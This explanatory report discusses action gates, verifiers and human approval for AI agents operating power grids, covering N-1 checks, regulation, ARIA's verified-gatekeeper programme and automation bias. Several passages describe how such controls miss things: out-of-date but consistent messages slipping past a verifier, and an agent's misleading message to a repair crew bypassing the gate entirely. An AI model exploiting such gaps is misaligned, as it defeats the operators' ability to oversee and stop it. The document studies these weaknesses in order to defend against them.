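Only 3 of the 257 episodes with errors in the forecasts or estimates led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions began with an error by the last agent. In the worst case, a unit error raised the voltage to 106.7% of normal, above the 105% limit, even though every measurement was correct. This supports putting the gate between the last agent and the equipment.

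Bahi and Masrur's verifier compares the agents' messages with measurements and a simplified grid model, and corrects unsafe actions. With the verifier in place, no voltage left the permitted range on the test days, although simpler detectors with the same correction step did nearly as well. The verifier mostly missed messages that were out of date but consistent with one another. An old forecast and an old estimate can agree, so the gate should limit the age of each message as well as the age of its own model.

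### What a full N-1 gate would add

Neither Rafy's gate nor Xia's simulates a further failure. A gate that did would apply a longer rule:

release = the command is well formed AND the grid is within limits with nothing failed AND it is within limits after each listed failure

On Rafy's 14-bus grid, this means 25 more calculations, one for each branch and generator. At the speed of the original check, they would take about five milliseconds in total. The time matters more on large grids, and *AgentiGrid* (2026) describes an agent that already runs studies on a 10,000-bus model. On a model that size, the gate could run the base-case check first and do the additional calculations only for proposals that pass.

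The full rule would block both of the three-bus proposals that TwinGridShield would release. But it relies more heavily on the model, because it requires predicting what would happen after a failure that has not occurred. Xia's trial step can confirm how the grid responds to part of an action, but no operator would trip a healthy line to confirm a prediction about what happens when it fails.

The gate can still replace part of that prediction with independent readings. It can take line flows from separate meters instead of from the model, then apply the outage factor, which is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line.

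Suppose the gate's model of the three-bus grid has bus 1 exporting 150 MW, but the real export is 165 MW. The model puts 100 MW on line 1-3 and 50 MW on line 1-2, which has a limit of 160 MW. If line 1-3 trips, all of its flow moves to line 1-2 (the factor is 1), so the model predicts 150 MW there and the grid passes the check. Separate meters would read 110 MW on line 1-3 and 55 MW on line 1-2. With those readings, the same calculation gives 165 MW, which is over the limit, so the gate refuses the action.

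The factor still comes from records of the lines' connections and impedances. Each time a line trips or goes out for maintenance, operators can compare the measured shift in flows with the shift predicted from the factor, and correct the records if the two differ.

### What it would still miss

A gate that calculates only steady-state flows and voltages cannot determine whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a fault. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave language models ten short circuits on a test grid and asked them to find the three most dangerous, simulate them and evaluate remedies. One short circuit, which lasted 160 milliseconds, made the grid unstable. A steady-state N-1 check does not include the duration of a short circuit.

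GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed this work in all ten runs, and two of the Claude models did so in nine. A typical run took six to twelve minutes, which is too slow for a gate to repeat for every action but fast enough to prepare stability limits in advance. The simulator was essential to the result. In one of the other dangerous cases, the lowest voltage was 66% of normal, but all five models that could complete the task estimated it at 68–72%.

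The remedies were also hard to guess. Installing a synchronous condenser, a spinning machine that supports voltage, at one bus stabilised the grid and reduced the severity score from 1 to 0.08. Adding a second one at a different bus raised the score back up to 0.93.

N-1 also doesn't test whether an action serves any purpose. If an agent on the three-bus grid disconnects half the customers for no reason, bus 1 needs to export only 50 MW, and the grid passes every outage on the list more easily than before, so a gate that tested only N-1 would approve the action. The gate needs a separate limit on disconnecting customers, as TwinGridShield has, but it would still approve a needless disconnection below that limit.

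A gate can check only what an agent proposes. In the outage-pair benchmark, the language models could change generators' output to make the worst cases less severe, and any improvement counted toward their score. None of the four models tried, although a simple script reduced the severity by about 8%. If a grid depends on an agent to act after a failure and the agent proposes nothing, the gate has nothing to block or release, and only a fallback can help.

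## Who has the last word over an AI's action

An action gate can block a command, but people still have to decide which limits it enforces and who takes over when it cannot evaluate a command. Government agencies mostly recommend that a person make the final decision on anything that affects equipment. A British research programme set out to give that decision to software that checks a mathematical proof of safety.

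### What AI does in control rooms

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools already in use at the Texas grid operator. One forecasts how much energy batteries have left and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other looks for unusual spikes in market prices. Neither operates equipment. ERCOT expects later tools to recommend actions at critical moments so that operators can decide faster. It regards language models as support for experts, partly because their answers are probabilistic and they were trained on little data about power systems.

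An AI's error can reach the grid even when a person makes every decision. Operators decide what to do with a forecast, but they cannot test it by simulation as they can a switching plan. If the forecast overstates the energy in the batteries by 500 megawatt-hours, an operator may rely on power that runs out early, and will discover the mistake only when it does.

*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a similar role for AI in a tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that helps operators interpret alarms. The model runs on site, and Choi notes that utilities avoid the cloud because of NERC's cyber security standards. Choi also lists extreme cases missing from an AI's training as an obstacle and asks how AI fits with the NERC certification that human operators need. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission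 is funding AI to support operators in real time.

Regulators are still finding out which AI utilities use. Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reports that New York's Public Service Commission launched an inquiry covering gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026. Utilities must now report on their AI twice a year, and the first reports were due within 60 days. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) lists inspections, outage management and customer service among the current uses. The utilities' reports must explain what each AI does and whether it is a generative model or an older kind of machine learning. To test the controller, a regulator would also need to know what equipment each AI can operate and who can stop it.

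### The case for a human decision

The fullest official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. It covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, and advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information.

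The advice is less strict for other kinds of AI. CISA notes that some local controllers already run small predictive models, for instance to balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Operators can review recommendations from an AI that controls nothing through their existing process for approving changes. An AI that acts directly needs more caution because a problem may escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved. If an AI changes the control logic itself, a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor should trigger human intervention.

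The main argument for a human decision is that people know things that are missing from the software's data. An operator may have just heard from a crew that a transformer is leaking oil, while the grid model still lists it as healthy. A gate would approve an action that puts more load on the transformer, but the operator would refuse it. CISA adds that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for an emergency. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI as an aid to trained operators, who still make the decisions.

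CISA also recommends that owners add the AI's failures to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it, and set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people. This comes close to testing the controller, but the guidance is voluntary and does not specify which AI failures to simulate or what the grid must withstand. A contingency list could specify both, with entries for an AI that stops and for one that sends its worst permitted command.

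### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is unclear which grid AIs belong to that class. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An AI that disconnects customers to prevent a collapse would probably qualify, but one that reschedules generators to save money might not, even though its mistakes could do as much damage. However, the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so the owner of a scheduling AI could not safely assume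 that it is exempt.

Under the Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, but the Act does not require them to approve each action. An AI that acts through a gate could therefore comply, as long as a competent person is watching and has the authority to intervene.

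The system must also stop in a safe state. If a grid relies on an AI for corrective action, the AI's owner would therefore need a fallback like the simple relay on the three-bus grid.

If a high-risk AI seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must report the disruption within two days of learning about it. The North American standard for automatic schemes allows 120 days, but that is for a full analysis rather than a first report.

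The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems classed by their use, which include infrastructure safety components. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and machinery, it proposed 2 August 2028.

### The case for a verified gatekeeper

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, David Dalrymple (2025) argues for a different final check. He was then directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He expects AI to make grids cheaper to run, because operators keep large safety margins when they cannot tell how close they are to a blackout. He puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year.

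Dalrymple objects to ordinary testing because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible conditions, and because a patch for one failure may introduce another. For example, a rule that stops an AI from shutting down a power station when demand is high could also block an emergency shutdown. He mentions that nuclear standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. By the rule used earlier for years without a failure, an operator would need 30,000 such years to show this from experience alone.

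In his alternative, engineers first write the safety requirements as equations, with help from AI. The AI must then supply a proof that its actions will keep the grid within those limits, and a separate program checks the proof before the AI goes into service. Once it is in service, monitoring software continually compares the real grid with the mathematical model, because the proof holds only while the two agree.

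This arrangement relies on the fact that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a controller must keep the voltage within 5% of normal. Each second it removes a fifth of any deviation, and outside events can add at most 1 percentage point. Then:

largest deviation a second later = 0.8 × largest deviation now + largest disturbance

If the voltage starts anywhere within the 5% limit, the largest deviation a second later is 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5%. The same calculation applies to every later second, so the voltage always stays within the limit. A real controller needs a far more complicated formula. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes training neural networks to find such formulas and using a small, trusted program to check them.

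The largest disturbance in this proof comes from the contingency list. If losing a power station can add 2 percentage points, the sum becomes 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6%, which is above the 5% limit, and the proof fails. The designer would need a controller that removes two fifths of the deviation each second, because 0.6 × 5 + 2 = 5. If nobody had listed the power station, the checker would have accepted the original proof.

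The Iberian blackout, which opens Dalrymple's essay, shows how hard it can be to choose the right equation. Investigators had not yet found the cause when he wrote, and one of his examples of a safety requirement was that voltage should never fall below a set level. The later inquiry found that voltage had been too high. Engineers can write an upper limit as easily as a lower one. But a valid proof that the transmission voltage would stay below Spain's limit would not have kept the transformer near Granada in service, because its relay responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer.

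### Why Safeguarded AI changed course

The first version of the programme's plan, from early 2024, was for ARIA to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas. It also had the political aim of using those demonstrations to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified gatekeeper.

The technical plan changed first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI to write the proofs, but he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed.

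In May 2026, the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, revised the plan, moving the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for writing and checking proofs. The plan also no longer assumes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper, which Ammann considers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build verified systems whether or not governments require them.

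Its first application is cyber security. Dalrymple had favoured that direction because results arrive faster in software than in physical systems, and because more people can now carry out sophisticated attacks with AI. There is a precedent in an American military research programme that built software with formal proofs, including for a helicopter that carries people. The software held up when experts tried to break in.

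That success is only partial evidence for a grid controller. A proof about software can refer to the exact code that will run, but a proof about a grid refers to a model of its lines, loads and relays, and the model may be wrong. Ammann still lists grid balancing among the intended uses, with engineers certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system. This resembles the arrangement of a learned controller and a simple fallback, but the plan gives no example of a grid that runs this way. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

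The cybersecurity work may still be useful for an action gate. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use instead of dedicated wires. Such a firewall could help block ways of bypassing the gate, but it would not make the gate's grid model more accurate.

### Speed and workload

A person can approve a planned outage, where hours or days are available, and can also handle an overload that a line can carry for several minutes. No one could have approved each step in Spain, where the final cascade took less than half a minute. CISA, however, is concerned that an AI may itself be too slow for equipment with strict deadlines, especially if it sends data to a distant server.

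In the fastest cases, people can approve only the rule that the controller will follow, as operators already do with relays and remedial action schemes. Requiring a person to approve every action would therefore exclude AI from work that other automatic equipment does without such approval.

AI systems can also request more approvals than people can properly review. An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. If an operator needs two minutes to read each one properly, reading them all takes 9.6 hours. Sixty such agents would make 17,280 proposals a day, enough to keep 24 people busy around the clock. A smaller staff would probably approve proposals without reading them.

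A gate can reduce the load by deciding the clear cases itself. If it referred 2% of those proposals to a person, the work would fall to about 11.5 hours a day, or roughly half the hours of one desk staffed around the clock. Obvious candidates for the operator to refer are proposals close to a limit, actions that are hard to reverse, and any that rest on a measurement the gate could not confirm.

With a verified gatekeeper, people do most of their work before the AI goes into service. Ammann expects them to focus on the requirements and assumptions, because a mistaken one undermines every proof that depends on it. This is a better use of engineers' time than reading thousands of routine proposals. The work continues after the first approval, because a new transformer or a changed relay setting can make an old assumption false.

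### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators overlooked a problem this way when they took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well.

In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues described in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the computer had not pointed out, and they followed its wrong advice when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

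Expertise makes people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but many experts still accept them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 on 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82% to about 45%. These percentages do not transfer directly from reading images to running a grid, but they make it unsafe to assume that a trained operator will catch most of an AI's mistakes.

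An operator behind an action gate may be under even more pressure to agree, because the screen shows both the AI's proposal and the gate's approval. If both rely on the same wrong measurement, the approval appears to confirm the proposal but repeats its error. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. A gate could support this by showing an independent reading next to the predicted one.

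A utility could also measure how often its staff catch unsafe proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a person who reviews 288 a day sees an unsafe one about every three and a half days, which is too seldom to stay alert for. Supervisors could add one deliberately unsafe proposal, with no connection to the equipment, to each eight-hour shift. After a year they would have 1,095 results. If the staff caught only half, the utility should not count their approval as a strong safeguard.

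Proofs might produce the same bias. A manager who reads that a controller is "proved safe" may not ask which failures the proof included or how old the grid model was. Ammann's plan includes tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, so people can examine the requirements instead of trusting the result. No one yet knows how well such tools work on a real grid.

Automation bias gets worse as operators' skills fade. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run the system without it. If an AI handled every ordinary day, operators would take over only on the worst days, with little recent practice. Regular shifts with the AI switched off would maintain their skills and confirm that the grid can run without it.

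### Accountability

Responsibility seems clear when a named operator approves an action. CISA and its partners say that people are ultimately responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. In North America, NERC penalizes companies, so a utility cannot avoid a penalty by saying that its AI chose the action.

A signature can also place responsibility on someone who had no real chance to prevent the mistake, such as an operator with twenty seconds to judge an AI's plan and no independent measurements. The people who set up that arrangement should answer for it too. The German regulator took a similar view of E.ON's software after the 2006 disturbance.

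With a verified gatekeeper, responsibility shifts towards whoever wrote the requirements. An advantage is that a regulator can examine the written requirements before anything goes wrong. But several organisations may have contributed. The supplier proves that the controller respects a limit, the line's owner provides the limit, and the grid operator provides the model. If the line then fails below its rating, the proof may still be valid, and every organisation may claim to have done its part.

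Ammann identifies a related difficulty in passing a proof between organisations. A regulator who receives one needs good reason to believe that it concerns the controller in service, not an earlier version. Each approval should therefore name the controller version, the grid model and the person responsible for each assumption. CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other software. After an incident, investigators could then tell which commands came from the AI and which from a person.

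### Whether "safe" can be as exact as a line rating

Engineers disagree about how far their safety methods can extend to general-purpose AI. Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely. In a 2024 paper on the assurance of AI systems, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider this infeasible for AI based on machine learning, so they propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes.

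Their approach fits the action gate well because the guard needs a description only of the states the grid must avoid, not of everything the AI might do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in many applications the guard itself needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as when a self-driving car's guard has to recognise a pedestrian. A grid has an advantage because ordinary instruments measure current and voltage directly. The guard can still be wrong if its records are wrong, as in Xia's experiment with solar plants listed on the wrong phase.

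Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is more doubtful about applying the methods of high-reliability engineering to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Those methods depend on knowing exactly what a product should do and under what conditions. But people would want a general AI because it could find solutions nobody had specified, in situations nobody had foreseen. An engineer can test a relay against its specification, but an AI meant to solve whatever problem comes up has no comparable specification.

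The two positions conflict less on a grid than they appear to. If an AI can only set the output of three batteries, engineers can calculate the effect of every setting without knowing why the AI chose it. Byrnes's objection has little force in that case, but it becomes serious when the AI can affect the world in ways that the guard does not model.

Even a line rating is less exact than it looks, as the conflicting limits for the Sammis-Star line showed. A rating is still useful because it has a number, an owner and a way to measure whether the flow on the line exceeds it. Many requirements for an AI controller can take the same form. Engineers can limit how many megawatts the controller may change, how fast it may change them and how old its data may be. Water utilities could set similar limits for pressure and chlorine levels.

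A power-flow program cannot check every requirement. Suppose a gate allows an AI to disconnect up to 50 MW in an emergency, and the AI can choose between a factory and a district where many people rely on medical equipment at home. Both choices have the same effect on line flows. A list of protected customers would settle this case, but somebody has to draw up the list and decide how to weigh a hospital with a backup generator against a household without one. Ammann treats such choices as a problem of finding out what level of risk the affected people would accept.

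Ammann's plan would also allow probabilistic requirements, such as a cap on how much an action may raise the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. This could permit useful actions that a strict rule would block. But it would require the probability estimates that N-1 lets operators avoid, and a proof checker can only confirm that the conclusion follows from those estimates.

The requirements that are hardest to enforce concern what a general-purpose agent communicates. Suppose an agent has no switching tools but can message repair crews, and it mistakenly tells a crew that line 1-2 is ready for maintenance. The crew opens the line by hand, so the gate never receives a command to test. "Do not mislead the crew" is a reasonable requirement, but no instrument measures compliance the way a meter measures current. The operator can make the requirement easier to enforce by treating any message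 that could lead someone to operate equipment as a proposed action. The gate would simulate the line opening before the message went out, and the crew would accept the instruction only with the gate's approval attached.
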